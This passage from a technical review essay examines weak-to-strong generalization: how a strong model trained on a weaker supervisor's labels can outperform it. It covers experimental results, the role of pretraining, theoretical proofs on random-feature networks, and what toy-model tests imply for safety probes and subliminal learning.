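| Language classification | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Higher PGR | Rewarding confidence: from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
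| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Lower PGR | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, rarely above 20% | Little change | Extra training on the text of the conversations: 10–20 points |

The confidence method adds a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's own answers, even when they contradict the weak labels. This helps only if those answers are worth reinforcing, and an untrained student's answers would be guesses.

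The chess results show a weakness of PGR. The GPT-4 models were pretrained on chess games and could solve some puzzles without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning with very weak supervisors, some students solved fewer puzzles than before. A student can therefore have a positive PGR, because it beats its supervisor, even though fine-tuning made it worse at the puzzles.

Reward modelling is the task closest to alignment practice, and the ordinary method did worst there. To get the improvement in the last row, Burns and colleagues trained the student to predict the text of the conversations before training it on the weak labels. This text did not show which replies people had preferred. The PGR rose even though the ceiling model got the same extra training. Training on relevant text seems to make the wanted distinction easier to elicit, much as training to predict product reviews led Radford and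 colleagues' network to track sentiment. However, some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the text may have helped the student indirectly.

The basic effect also appears in open models. The research group EleutherAI found consistent gains on 21 language datasets using Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B. Most changes to the training method did not help, and only a version of the confidence method showed signs of a consistent benefit.

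A pretrained student may still gain little over its supervisor, depending on what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. In one test, Burns and colleagues fitted linear probes to a pretrained model's activations. When they flipped labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels, since it could not predict the errors and learned the underlying pattern. When the labels came from a probe that used a subset of the same activations, the student could reproduce the errors and gained little. In a more extreme test on the language tasks, they wrote the supervisor's answer into each prompt, and the average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% because the student could copy the answer.

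### Pretraining leakage and the image test

Burns and colleagues worried that their results were too optimistic because of what they call *pretraining leakage*. Their models had learned from text written by people, and some of it probably showed people doing the test tasks well. For example, simple science questions like those in one of the datasets very likely appeared in the pretraining data in some form. A student model that has already seen good answers needs only a reminder from its supervisor. A future model could not have learned superhuman abilities from human examples, so weak labels might be worse at bringing them out.

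Another result from the same paper fits this worry. On many tasks, showing the largest models five correctly labelled examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning them, so the knowledge they needed was already easy to elicit.

To remove the leakage, they turned to images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without any labels. They froze each DINO network and trained only a linear layer on top of it, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 ImageNet photographs. They tested on another 10,000. The accuracies are in percent:

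| Student | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 57.8 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 41.5 |

Both students clearly beat AlexNet. The second improved on it by 7.6 points and the first by only 4.1, but the second has the lower PGR because its ceiling is so much higher. PGR measures how much of a student's potential the weak labels bring out, so it can rank students differently from accuracy.

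The DINO networks were pretrained without class labels, so leaked labels can't explain the gain. Their features still came entirely from pretraining, and only the linear layer learned from AlexNet. Testing whether the gain depends on pretraining would require two more students with the same architecture, one with a linear layer trained on top of frozen random weights and one with all its weights learned from AlexNet's labels. The experiment does show that pretraining doesn't have to include examples of the task being done, or any human text. DINO's pretraining was also fairly narrow by the standards of language models, since it used ImageNet's own training photographs.

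### Weak-to-strong training at 471 checkpoints

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, varied the student's pretraining directly by using 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students, with Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B as supervisors. The task was to identify which of two replies to a user had been preferred by people or a model, on one dataset about harmlessness and one about helpfulness. Each dataset supplied 4,000 examples with correct labels, 4,000 for the supervisor to label, and 4,000 for testing. At every checkpoint, they froze the student's network and trained a linear output layer on the supervisor's labels for one pass, then averaged the results over five runs.

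The pattern was similar for both models and both datasets. Students from the earliest checkpoints did poorly, later ones improved and overtook the supervisor, and accuracy then fluctuated around a plateau. On Pythia, the method failed for roughly the first 15 checkpoints.

The failures at the first 15 of 154 checkpoints cover less than 3% of pretraining, or about 8 billion tokens, because Pythia's developers saved checkpoints much more often at the beginning. Those 15 are the random starting weights, ten checkpoints from the first 512 steps, and four more up to step 4,000 of 143,000.

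Yao and colleagues also trained linear probes on the checkpoints' final-layer activations, using correct labels. Over the first 50 checkpoints, they measured how much of the variation in the students' accuracy the probes' accuracy could account for ($R^2$). They did the same for the model's *evaluation loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

| Student and dataset | $R^2$ with probe accuracy | $R^2$ with evaluation loss |
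|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The often-quoted 0.90 is the highest of four quite different values. Probe accuracy was a better predictor than evaluation loss in three settings and no better in the fourth.

A strong correlation is also expected from the design, because the student and the probe read the same frozen network. The student is trained on weak labels and the probe on correct ones, but both must fail if the activations contain no usable information about which reply is better. The correlation confirms that the student needs this information, though it shows little about how a student corrects its supervisor's mistakes.

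Yao and colleagues attribute the plateau in the students' accuracy to errors in the weak labels. But the probes' accuracy also levelled off, even though they learned from correct labels, so the plateau may come at least partly from the activations, which stop becoming more informative about these two tasks.

#### What freezing the network leaves untested

Yao and colleagues conclude that pretraining is "fundamentally necessary" for weak-to-strong generalization in large language models. They support this with theorems about a simplified student model, and acknowledge that other theoretical work has found gains without pretraining.

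The experiment compares different amounts of pretraining, starting from an untrained network. Only the output layer was trained on the weak labels, so the experiment doesn't include a network trained from scratch. (An appendix describes the models as "fine-tuned", with a learning rate more typical of training a whole network, but according to the main text the backbone was frozen.) At the first Pythia checkpoint, the student was therefore a linear classifier on random features. Its failure shows that those features were inadequate for the task, but it doesn't show what the network could learn if training on the weak labels updated all its weights.

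Freezing a model's weights affects its accuracy even after full pretraining. On some of Burns and colleagues' language tasks, linear probes trained on correct labels averaged 72%, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels reached 82%. Probes trained on correct labels reached 78% if the model had first been fine-tuned on weak labels. That fine-tuning had improved the model's representation of the right answer, which can't happen when the weights are frozen.

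Training from scratch might well have failed anyway. The weak-label set had only 4,000 examples, and Kovaleva and colleagues' much smaller BERT learned nothing useful about QNLI from 130,000 correctly labelled ones. A fairer test would use far more weak labels and a task that a network can learn from scratch, such as sentiment classification.

#### Was the early student the stronger model?

A more serious problem is that the supervisor may have been trained on far more text than the student's first checkpoints. Yao and colleagues name the supervisor model without giving a checkpoint, and they plot its accuracy as one fixed line across all the student's checkpoints, which suggests that they used the finished Pythia-1B.

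Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. At step 4,000, Pythia-6.9B had about seven times as many weights as the finished Pythia-1B but had read only 2.8% as many tokens. It had therefore received about

$$6.8\times0.028\approx0.19$$

of the supervisor's compute, or a fifth. It would not have caught up until around step 21,000. Burns and colleagues ranked their models by pretraining compute, and on that scale the first 15 checkpoints were the weaker party. Compute is only a rough guide to ability, but the random weights at step 0 were certainly not a strong student.

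Knowing the ceiling at each checkpoint, which is the student's score when trained on correct labels, would settle the matter. If an early student's ceiling is below the supervisor's score, there is no gap to recover and PGR is meaningless. For example, if the supervisor scores 65%, the ceiling is 55% and the student gets 52%, the formula gives $(-13)/(-10)$, or 130%, even though the student is worse than its supervisor. Yao and colleagues describe training ceiling models, but their plots across pretraining show only the student and the supervisor.

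The early failures could therefore have two causes. The student may have lacked the features it needed to avoid copying the supervisor's mistakes, or it may have been too weak to outperform this supervisor whatever labels it was trained on. Both come from too little pretraining, so the practical lesson for developers is the same: size alone doesn't make a network a strong student. The difference matters for explaining how the method works, because the second cause would apply to any comparison between a weak model and a more capable one.

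Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B have checkpoints at the same steps, so researchers could pair each student with a supervisor from the same step and measure the ceiling at each one. If the PGR stayed low at early checkpoints where the ceiling was clearly above the supervisor's performance, the student's features would be the more likely cause. If the PGR was high at every checkpoint with such a gap, pretraining would matter mainly by making the student stronger.

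Varying the supervisor's pretraining is practical. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) did this for models that predict properties of molecules, using 150 weak supervisors of three sizes, pretrained for 1 to 50 passes over the data. Across the paper's experiments, comparing the supervisor's and student's representations made it possible to predict the student's error, so the models' size and overall ability are not the only things that matter.

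### What the supervisor and the student each know

Two models with the same accuracy can answer different questions correctly. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked whether such differences explain why weak-to-strong training works better on some tasks than others in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion weights with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained every pair on 15 of the language tasks from Burns and colleagues.

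Their measure of similarity is based on how often two models agree beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}} .$$

For example, two models might answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies of 80% and 75%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 60% of questions and both wrong on 5%, so the expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 65%. If they actually agree on 86%, $\kappa$ is $0.21/0.35$, or 0.6. The full version of $\kappa$ uses the probabilities the models give to each answer.

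Students gained more on tasks where they had initially been less similar to their supervisor. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but much of it reflects the difference in accuracy between the two models, since a student has more to gain from a much more accurate supervisor. After Goel and colleagues controlled for this difference, the correlation was −0.35, and similarity accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation. They caution that they have not shown that dissimilarity causes the gains.

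The student's average accuracy rose from 75.1% before training to 82.5% afterwards, compared with 79.2% for the supervisor and 86.3% for the student trained on correct labels. These averages correspond to a PGR of about 46%. The supervisor started ahead of the student because it had already learned the tasks from correct labels.

To find out where the gains came from, Goel and colleagues sorted the test questions by which models answered them correctly. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but the ceiling model got right, the weakly trained student was right 71.9% of the time. It can't have learned these answers by copying the supervisor, so the labels brought out something the student could already do. On questions that the supervisor got right but the ceiling model got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues conclude from this that the supervisor passed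 on knowledge of its own.

The second figure probably overstates this transfer. It covers only questions that one training run on correct labels got wrong, and another such run with different random choices would get some of them right. Repeating the ceiling training would show how many. If the transfer is real, the usual ceiling is too low. A student that combined everything the ceiling model and the supervisor got right would reach 89.2%.

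*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses a theoretical model in which a task needs a hard skill that is useful in many areas and an easy one specific to the task. The student has the hard skill from pretraining and learns the easy one from the supervisor's labels, so the supervisor doesn't need the hard skill. Training on those labels for too long can make the student forget the hard skill. Burns and colleagues saw a similar pattern in reward modelling. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had finished one pass over the data.

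An earlier paper, *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), proves that, under certain conditions, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the student's disagreement with the weak labels after training. If the supervisor's average squared error is 0.30 and the student's predictions still differ from its labels by 0.10 by the same measure, the student's error is at most about 0.20. One condition is that the student's pretrained features can express the right answer. An untrained student may disagree with its supervisor just as much, but only because it has failed to learn.

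#### Using the student's own answers

Recent methods draw on the student's prior knowledge much more directly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 search for better ways to train Qwen3-4B with labels from a model with half a billion weights. Two of the researchers first spent a week tuning several earlier methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 23% on a dataset of preferences between chat replies. The agents reached 97% in five days. They could check their scores without limit, which favours methods that suit one test, but their best method also worked on checking mathematics and code.

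One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 78%, shows what pretraining contributes. It asks the student for its own opinion before any training, estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example, and combines the two by Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, and a supervisor that is right 60% of the time chooses B. The odds in favour of A are

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}\approx1.56,$$

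or a probability of about 61%, so the method changes the label to A. An untrained student would have no opinion and start at 50%. The probability of A would then be 40%, and the supervisor's label would stand, right or wrong.

The same dependence limits these methods in pretrained models. A second method that Wen and colleagues tried on new tasks relied heavily on the student's initial predictions. It worked for mathematics but failed for code, where those predictions were much worse. When they applied the Bayesian method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was only half a point, which is within random variation. The pretrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that making the model choose A or B in a single token was too simple a way to elicit those preferences, and that letting it reason first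 might draw out more of what it knows.

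## When a student can beat its teacher without pretraining

The checkpoint experiments never trained a whole network from scratch on weak labels, so they leave open whether a student needs any pretraining to beat its weak supervisor, or teacher. Two mathematical results, on networks simple enough for proofs, give different answers, and both hold because they concern different learning problems. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* that a student with no pretraining can far outperform its teacher just by being larger. Yao and colleagues use a theorem by other researchers to argue that a student without pretraining learns nothing.

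### A student that is only larger

Medvedev and colleagues study networks with two layers. For an input $x$, each unit in the lower layer computes $\sigma(u_i\cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is a simple function such as ReLU. The top layer multiplies these values by weights $w_i$ and adds them up:

$$f(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\sigma(u_i\cdot x).$$

The lower-layer weights $u_i$ are random and stay fixed, so training changes only the $w_i$. The teacher's and student's random weights are generated the same way, but the student has many more units. The teacher is trained on unlimited correct labels, so all its errors come from having too few units. The student's top layer starts at zero and is trained only on the teacher's predictions.

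Error here means average squared error, scaled so that a network that always outputs zero has an error of 1. An error of 0.08 doesn't mean that 8% of answers are wrong.

In the simplest version, $\sigma$ leaves its input unchanged, so both networks are linear. The inputs vary a lot in a few directions and only slightly in many others, and the target depends only on the strong directions. A teacher with few random units can't isolate those directions, so its best approximation also depends on the weak ones, and all of that dependence is error.

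A very wide student would eventually copy these errors, but it learns them last. If the inputs have variance $\lambda_j$ along direction $j$, then after training for a time $t$ the student has copied a share

$$1-e^{-\lambda_j t}$$

of the teacher's dependence on that direction. Take a strong direction with variance 1 and a weak one with variance 0.01. At $t=5$, the student has copied 99.3% of what the teacher learned along the strong direction but only 4.9% along the weak one. Since errors count as squares, the weak direction now contributes about 0.2% as much error as it does for the teacher. By $t=500$ the student has copied over 99% of both, and the teacher's mistakes are back.

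Early stopping therefore filters out errors, but only because the target lies in the directions the student learns first. If the target depended on a weak direction, stopping early would also keep the student from learning part of the right answer.

### The squared-error limit

In the linear model, Medvedev and colleagues proved that the student's error can be as small as the square of the teacher's, up to constants and logarithms. For ReLU networks, they obtained an exponent of 1.49 instead of 2, for targets that combine a linear function with an even polynomial. The ReLU result assumes that the random features behave like normally distributed ones, which experiments support well. If the teacher's error falls tenfold, the bound falls about 100-fold in the linear model and 31-fold for ReLU networks.

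The "weak" teacher in the ReLU theorem needs on the order of $d^{2k}$ units for a polynomial of degree $k$ in $d$ input dimensions, which is 100 million units for degree 2 and 100 dimensions. In simulations with a linear target, the student also beat far smaller teachers. With 32 input dimensions, teachers of 16 to 256 units and a student of 16,384 units, the student's lowest error was about $1.18\,L^{1.85}$, where $L$ is the teacher's error.

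For the linear networks, the fitted curve was $1.12\,L^{2.03}$. A teacher error of 0.08 then gives

$$1.12\times0.08^{2.03}\approx0.0066,$$

about a twelfth of the teacher's error.

One can see where the square comes from by splitting the teacher's prediction into two parts. The teacher is the best fit its units allow, so its prediction has the form

$$(1-L)f^*+e,$$

where $f^*$ is the target and $e$ is unrelated to it. With $L=0.08$, the teacher gets the target 8% too small, which contributes $0.08^2=0.0064$ to its error. The remaining 0.0736 comes from $e$. A perfect filter would remove $e$ completely, but the student would still learn a target that is 8% too small, because nothing in the labels reveals the correct size. Its error would be 0.0064, close to the 0.0066 from the fitted curve.

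Medvedev and colleagues proved a slightly lower limit that covers many more kinds of student:

$$L_{\text{student}}\ \ge\ \tfrac14\left(\sqrt{1+3L}-\sqrt{1-L}\right)^2\ \ge\ \tfrac34L^2 .$$

The first bound is about 0.0060 for $L=0.08$, but 0.65 for a teacher that has barely learned anything and has an error of 0.9. This kind of student therefore can't become a good model by learning from a nearly useless teacher, even though the share of the gap it recovers can approach 100% when the teacher is already good.

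The proof requires only that neither network could fit its own training labels better by shrinking all its predictions towards zero. A top layer that starts at zero and learns by gradient descent meets this condition on any fixed features, no matter when training stops. The limit therefore holds even if the student's features come from pretraining. A similar limit applies to a chain of students, each trained on the previous one's predictions. The proved minimum error for a chain is lower, about 0.0017 for a teacher error of 0.08, but it still shrinks only as the square of the teacher's error.

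In this theory, a student with only pretrained features can't beat the square. That limit doesn't apply to a student that also starts with a pretrained top layer and fine-tunes it, because such a student may already perform the task better than its teacher before training on any labels.

In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) raised the ReLU exponent from 1.49 to 2, again by assuming that the features behave like normally distributed ones. Their result is for targets made of a single spherical harmonic, roughly a pattern of one frequency on a sphere. With 100 dimensions, a teacher of 1,000 units and the simplest such pattern, the errors are on the order of 0.1 for the teacher and 0.01 for the student. For a target that mixes several frequencies, the student's error can be larger than the square of the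 teacher's because no single stopping time suits every part of the target.

### A target that a random start can't find

Yao and colleagues analyze a different problem, in which the target, $f(v_*\cdot x)$, depends on the input only through one hidden direction $v_*$. The student is given $f$ and has to learn $v_*$. It predicts $f(w\cdot x)$ and adjusts the unit vector $w$. The supervisor has the same form, with a fixed vector that points partly along $v_*$. The student is no larger than its supervisor, so its only possible advantage is a better starting point.

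How hard the direction is to find depends on the *information exponent* of $f$. One can write $f$ as a constant plus a weighted sum of the Hermite polynomials $z$, $z^2-1$, $z^3-3z$ and so on. The information exponent is the lowest degree among the polynomials in that sum. With an exponent of 1, the target has an overall upward or downward trend. The function $z^3-3z$ has an exponent of 3, so on normally distributed inputs it has neither a linear nor a quadratic trend. Yao and colleagues assume an exponent of at least 3.

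These targets give a random start very little to follow. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $v_*$. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the correlation between the student's output and the target $z^3-3z$ is $c^3$, so the pull towards the right direction is proportional to $c^2$. In $d$ dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt d$ with the target. For 10,000 dimensions that is 0.01, and

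$$\arccos(0.01)\approx89.4^\circ .$$

The student starts almost at a right angle to the target, so $c^2$ is only 0.0001. Random differences between training examples outweigh such a small pull toward the target. For a linear target, the correlation is $c$ rather than $c^2$, so the pull doesn't weaken in this way.

Yao and colleagues adapt a 2025 theorem by Jones-McCormick, Jagannath and Sen to show that a student fails to learn from a random initialization. The result assumes that the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of dimensions and that training uses each example once. In the limit of many dimensions, the student finishes as far from the target as it began, even if every label is correct.

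The theorem therefore describes a general failure to learn, which the supervisor's mistakes don't cause. The ceiling model fails too, so the student has no gap to recover. The supervisor beats both because its direction is already partly right.

#### Pretraining as a better starting direction

Yao and colleagues model pretraining as principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which unlabelled inputs vary most. Pretraining helps in this theory because that direction is related to $v_*$. The student starts with that direction, and the weak labels determine whether to keep or reverse it. This pretraining is much narrower than a language model's because it uses only inputs of the same kind as the task's. What it learns resembles what Maennel and colleagues' network learned from photographs with random labels.

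The start has to lie inside a *basin*, a region around the target where training on weak labels still pulls the student towards the correct direction. Within it, Yao and colleagues prove that

$$\langle\nabla \mathcal L_{\text{weak}}(w),\,w-v_*\rangle\ \ge\ \mu\|w-v_*\|^2-\phi\|w-v_*\| .$$

The left side is positive when a training step moves the student closer to the target. The number $\mu$ measures the strength of the pull toward the target, and $\phi$ bounds how much the supervisor's mistakes can distort that pull. The right side is positive as long as the student is more than $\phi/\mu$ away from the target. Within that distance, the mistakes can cancel the pull, so progress stalls. If the steps are small enough and the supervisor is good enough, a student that starts inside the basin stays there with high probability.

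The proved basin is tiny, and it stays the same size as the number of dimensions grows, while random starts concentrate closer to 90°. Yao and colleagues calculate radii of 0.6°, 2.7° and 6.1° for three example functions. Only the first, based on tanh, has an exponent of 3 or more, but the constants given for it work out to about 0.3° rather than 0.6°. The second keeps a quadratic trend, and the third is ReLU, which has an exponent of 1.

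These radii are worst-case guarantees, and simulations worked from much further away. The paper puts the practical basin at about 50°, but the researchers didn't measure where it ends. They set the cosine between the pretraining direction and the target to 0.65, an angle of 49.5°, and examined the gradients at that starting point.

Some of the simulated successes are also less impressive than they look, because the students started out better than the supervisor. The supervisor had a cosine of 0.5 with the target, and these students started at 0.7 and 0.9. A student that started at 0.4 is more convincing, because it started behind the supervisor and still overtook it when the step size was right. It probably did so by combining its own starting direction with the supervisor's. If the errors in the two directions are unrelated, the direction halfway between them has a cosine of about 0.58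 with the target, better than either. Training for too long would then move the student past this point towards the supervisor, and in the simulations too much training did make students worse again.

### Why both results hold

The two theories differ in nearly every respect that affects whether a student can learn:

| | Medvedev and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Simple, in directions the student learns first | One hidden direction, with no linear or quadratic trend |
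| Training examples | Unlimited | In proportion to the number of dimensions, each used once |
| What the student trains | The top layer only | The direction it reads from the input |
| The student's advantage | More units | A start close to the target |

When only the top layer learns, the squared error is convex, so gradient descent from zero leads to its minimum. A very wide random layer already responds to every direction, so training doesn't have to find a hidden one. Yao and colleagues' student does have to find the hidden direction, and the error surface around a random start is almost flat.

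Training from a random start can also succeed on their target, given enough data. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath showed in 2021 that, for inputs with no preferred direction, one pass of training needs roughly $d^{k-1}$ examples, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and the information exponent $k$ is at least 3. For an exponent of 3 and 10,000 dimensions, that is about 100 million examples, compared with tens of thousands if the number grew only in proportion to the dimensions.

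Extra width wouldn't solve the hard problem, however. On the inputs Medvedev and colleagues use, random ReLU features contain no odd patterns above degree 1, so even an infinitely wide version of their student could represent only the tiny linear part of a target like $z^3-3z$.

Yao and colleagues' claim that pretraining is necessary covers only language models. Their theorem assumes that tasks such as complex reasoning resemble targets with a high information exponent, so it can't establish the claim, and the evidence has to come from experiments.

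### Learning new features from weak labels

Medvedev and colleagues freeze the student's lower layer, but a student without pretraining can also beat its teacher when it has to learn features. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves this for a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters to every part of an image. The student starts from small random weights and learns its filters entirely from the teacher's labels.

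Each artificial image has three patches, two with signals about the correct label and one with noise. Some signals are easy and others are hard. The hard signals can appear with either sign, so they cancel out for the linear teacher, which can only guess on images where both signals are hard. When an image has one easy signal and one hard one, the teacher labels it correctly because of the easy signal, and the student can learn from that label to connect the hard signal with the right answer.

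How well the student does depends on how much data it has. In one simulation, 30% of the images had only hard signals, and the teacher was right 85.1% of the time, about what it would score by guessing on those images and getting the rest right. A student with 75 teacher-labelled images fitted every label but did no better than the teacher. With 2,000 images, it beat the teacher even though it again fitted the wrong labels. With 20,000, it became nearly perfect early in training, then got worse as it began to fit the teacher's mistakes. Early stopping is therefore important when labels are plentiful, but a student can sometimes beat its teacher without it.

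Oh and colleagues also tested real images from MNIST. They put two handwritten digits side by side, either both even or both odd, and trained the networks to tell which. To create hard signals they dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to 2% of their brightness, and they replaced the borders with noise. The teacher had one hidden layer and learned from 500 images. The student was a larger convolutional network. These are the average accuracies over five runs, in percent, with the standard deviation of the student's accuracy:

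| Teacher-labelled images | Teacher | Student | Student's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06 | 84.62 | 3.95 |
| 1,000 | 85.93 | 88.34 | 1.28 |
| 1,500 | 86.42 | 88.46 | 2.85 |
| 2,000 | 86.69 | 87.44 | 2.73 |
| 2,500 | 85.86 | 86.55 | 1.22 |

The student's advantage rises and then falls, as the theory suggests, but only the gain at 1,000 images is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a student can beat its teacher without pretraining than that a particular amount of data is best. The effect is also small, and the researchers designed the images to contain the easy and hard signals that the theory requires.

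### Limited data and regularization as filters

A student can filter out its teacher's errors without stopping training early or being larger than the teacher. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) gave the student and teacher the same linear model and training rule. The teacher fits a limited number of noisy examples exactly, so it learns some of the noise. The student then fits the teacher's predictions on $m$ new inputs exactly, using the smallest weights that do so.

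If the number of examples $m$ is at least the number of dimensions, the student copies the teacher perfectly and gains nothing. With fewer examples, it can keep only the part of the teacher's solution that lies in the directions its inputs span. Those inputs vary most along the strong directions, so the student keeps more of the teacher's solution there than along the weak ones. This helps if the discarded part contains more noise than signal. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the student loses signal and noise at the same rate, so discarding part of the solution doesn't help.

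Zeinalpour and Najafi worked out when the student beats its teacher, assuming the variance along the $i$-th direction is $i^{-\alpha}$. When $m$ grows in proportion to the number of dimensions and $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2, the student does better at every $m$ below the number of dimensions. For $\alpha$ between 2 and about 2.4, it does better only if $m$ is above a certain fraction of the number of dimensions. A small fixed number of examples can be too few, because the student then loses too much of the signal.

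Zeinalpour and Najafi also trained Medvedev and colleagues' linear networks to completion while limiting the student's examples or units. When examples are scarcer, the student can beat the teacher only within a certain range of $m$, and adding examples eventually removes its advantage. When units are scarcer, the student needs a minimum width to beat the teacher, and more examples help. With plenty of both, it copies the teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a similar pattern in language models, where Busbridge and colleagues found in 2025 that too many teacher-labelled examples eliminated the student's advantage.

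Another possible filter is *ridge regularization*, a penalty on large weights. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves that, when inputs vary equally in all directions and both models use this penalty, a student can beat its teacher only if the teacher's penalty was too small. The best penalty for the teacher is the variance of the label noise times the number of dimensions, divided by the number of examples. With 1,000 dimensions, 2,000 examples and a noise variance of 0.5, that is 0.25. A student can improve on a teacher that used 0.1 by applying some of the missing penalty itself, but no student penalty helps if the teacher used 0.25 or more.

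A student can beat even a teacher that uses the best ordinary penalty if the student penalizes some directions more than others in a way that suits the target. The paper suggests this advantage could come from a better architecture or more effective pretraining.

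## What this means for tests on small and untrained models

Much safety research relies on toy models, small networks in simplified settings that stand in for larger systems. Such tests can mislead in two ways. A method may fail only because the toy model lacks features that pretraining would supply. Bao and colleagues' truth probes, for example, were near chance on Llama with random weights and perfect on the pretrained model. A method may also succeed for a reason that won't hold in a large model. Sparse autoencoders got high interpretability scores on random networks because the features they found responded to single words.

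In a test of a safeguard, a false success is usually worse than a false failure, because developers may rely on protection they don't have. The reverse is true in a test for a danger, because a danger that depends on pretrained features won't show up in a toy model that lacks them, and developers may take its absence as evidence of safety.

### Four versions of one network

Researchers could catch many of these errors by running a method on four versions of the same architecture:

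- with random weights;
- trained from scratch on the task alone;
- small but broadly pretrained, then trained on the task;
- a series of checkpoints from that pretraining, each then trained on the task.

A public model family such as Pythia can supply all four. Training the initial random weights on the task gives the from-scratch network, and training the final checkpoint on the task gives the pretrained one. Size and architecture stay the same throughout.

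The following example and all its numbers are invented. A lab wants a linear probe that detects lies in a written bargaining game. Each transcript begins with a seller's private notes about a used car, and in half the transcripts the seller then says something that contradicts the notes. The researchers use a language model with 160 million weights and test the probe on 1,000 transcripts, so guessing would score 50%. These are five results they might get, in percent:

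| Result | Random weights | From scratch | 1% of pretraining | 10% of pretraining | Fully pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 85 | 86 | 86 | 87 |
| B | 52 | 86 | 87 | 86 | 88 |
| C | 52 | 56 | 58 | 74 | 88 |
| D | 52 | 86 | 80 | 69 | 61 |
| E | 52 | 55 | 54 | 56 | 57 |

With 1,000 transcripts, each score has a standard error of 1 to 1.6 points, so differences of two or three points mean little.

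In result A, the probe probably relies on wording. Perhaps lying sellers write longer answers. The researchers can't conclude anything about lie detection in this model or a larger one, and they should fix the transcripts before testing a larger model.

Result B shows that the probe needs learned features and that training on the game alone can produce them. The researchers could therefore improve the probe on networks trained only on the game, which take little compute to train. They would still have to check that it works for the same reason in the pretrained model, for instance by testing it on both networks with sellers who lie about houses. If the probe dropped to chance on the from-scratch network but not on the pretrained one, its similar scores on the game would have come from different features.

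A researcher who tried only the from-scratch network in result C would have given up on a probe that works. The probe seems to need broad pretraining, and somewhere between 1% and 10% of it is enough for a clear effect. But the from-scratch network may have failed to learn the game, in which case more transcripts might help as much as pretraining. The researchers should therefore also measure how well each version plays.

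Result D is the most worrying for a safeguard. The probe does well on the toy model but gets worse with more pretraining, so its success there is no reason to expect it to work on a large model. Result E could mean either that the probe is a bad idea or that the network is too small, and only a test on a larger pretrained model could settle which.

None of these results would show that the probe works on a frontier model, but results B and C would justify testing it at the next size up. Size can matter on its own. In *Echo Chamber*, a smaller and a larger model with the same pretraining data settled on different answer formats.

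### Subliminal learning in digit networks and language models

Research on *subliminal learning* shows how a toy model and a pretrained model can give different results. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model can pick up a trait from its teacher through data that seems unrelated to the trait. They showed this in language models and in a small network that classifies handwritten digits.

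In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the digit experiment 100 times. Their network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher started from random weights and learned to classify digits with the ten outputs. The student started from the same initial weights and learned only to reproduce the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Although it never trained on digits or labels, the student classified 55% of test digits correctly on average, ranging from 26% to 76% across runs. Guessing would give about 10%.

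A simplified calculation shows why the shared start matters. Let $\Delta$ be the change that digit training made to the teacher's weights, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the extra outputs respond to small changes in the weights. At first, the teacher's extra outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. A small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

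$$\Delta\cdot\left(\eta J^\top J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ \ge\ 0 .$$

The student's weights therefore move closer to the teacher's, or at worst get no farther away. The digit outputs use the same hidden layers as the extra outputs, so the student also gets better at recognizing digits.

The effect is weak but persists over many steps. Kitkana and Arora compared each training step with the step that would most improve digit classification. The cosine similarity between the two was positive 78% of the time but averaged only 0.0075. When they removed the part of each step that aligned with digit classification, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student learned to reproduce the extra outputs just as well.

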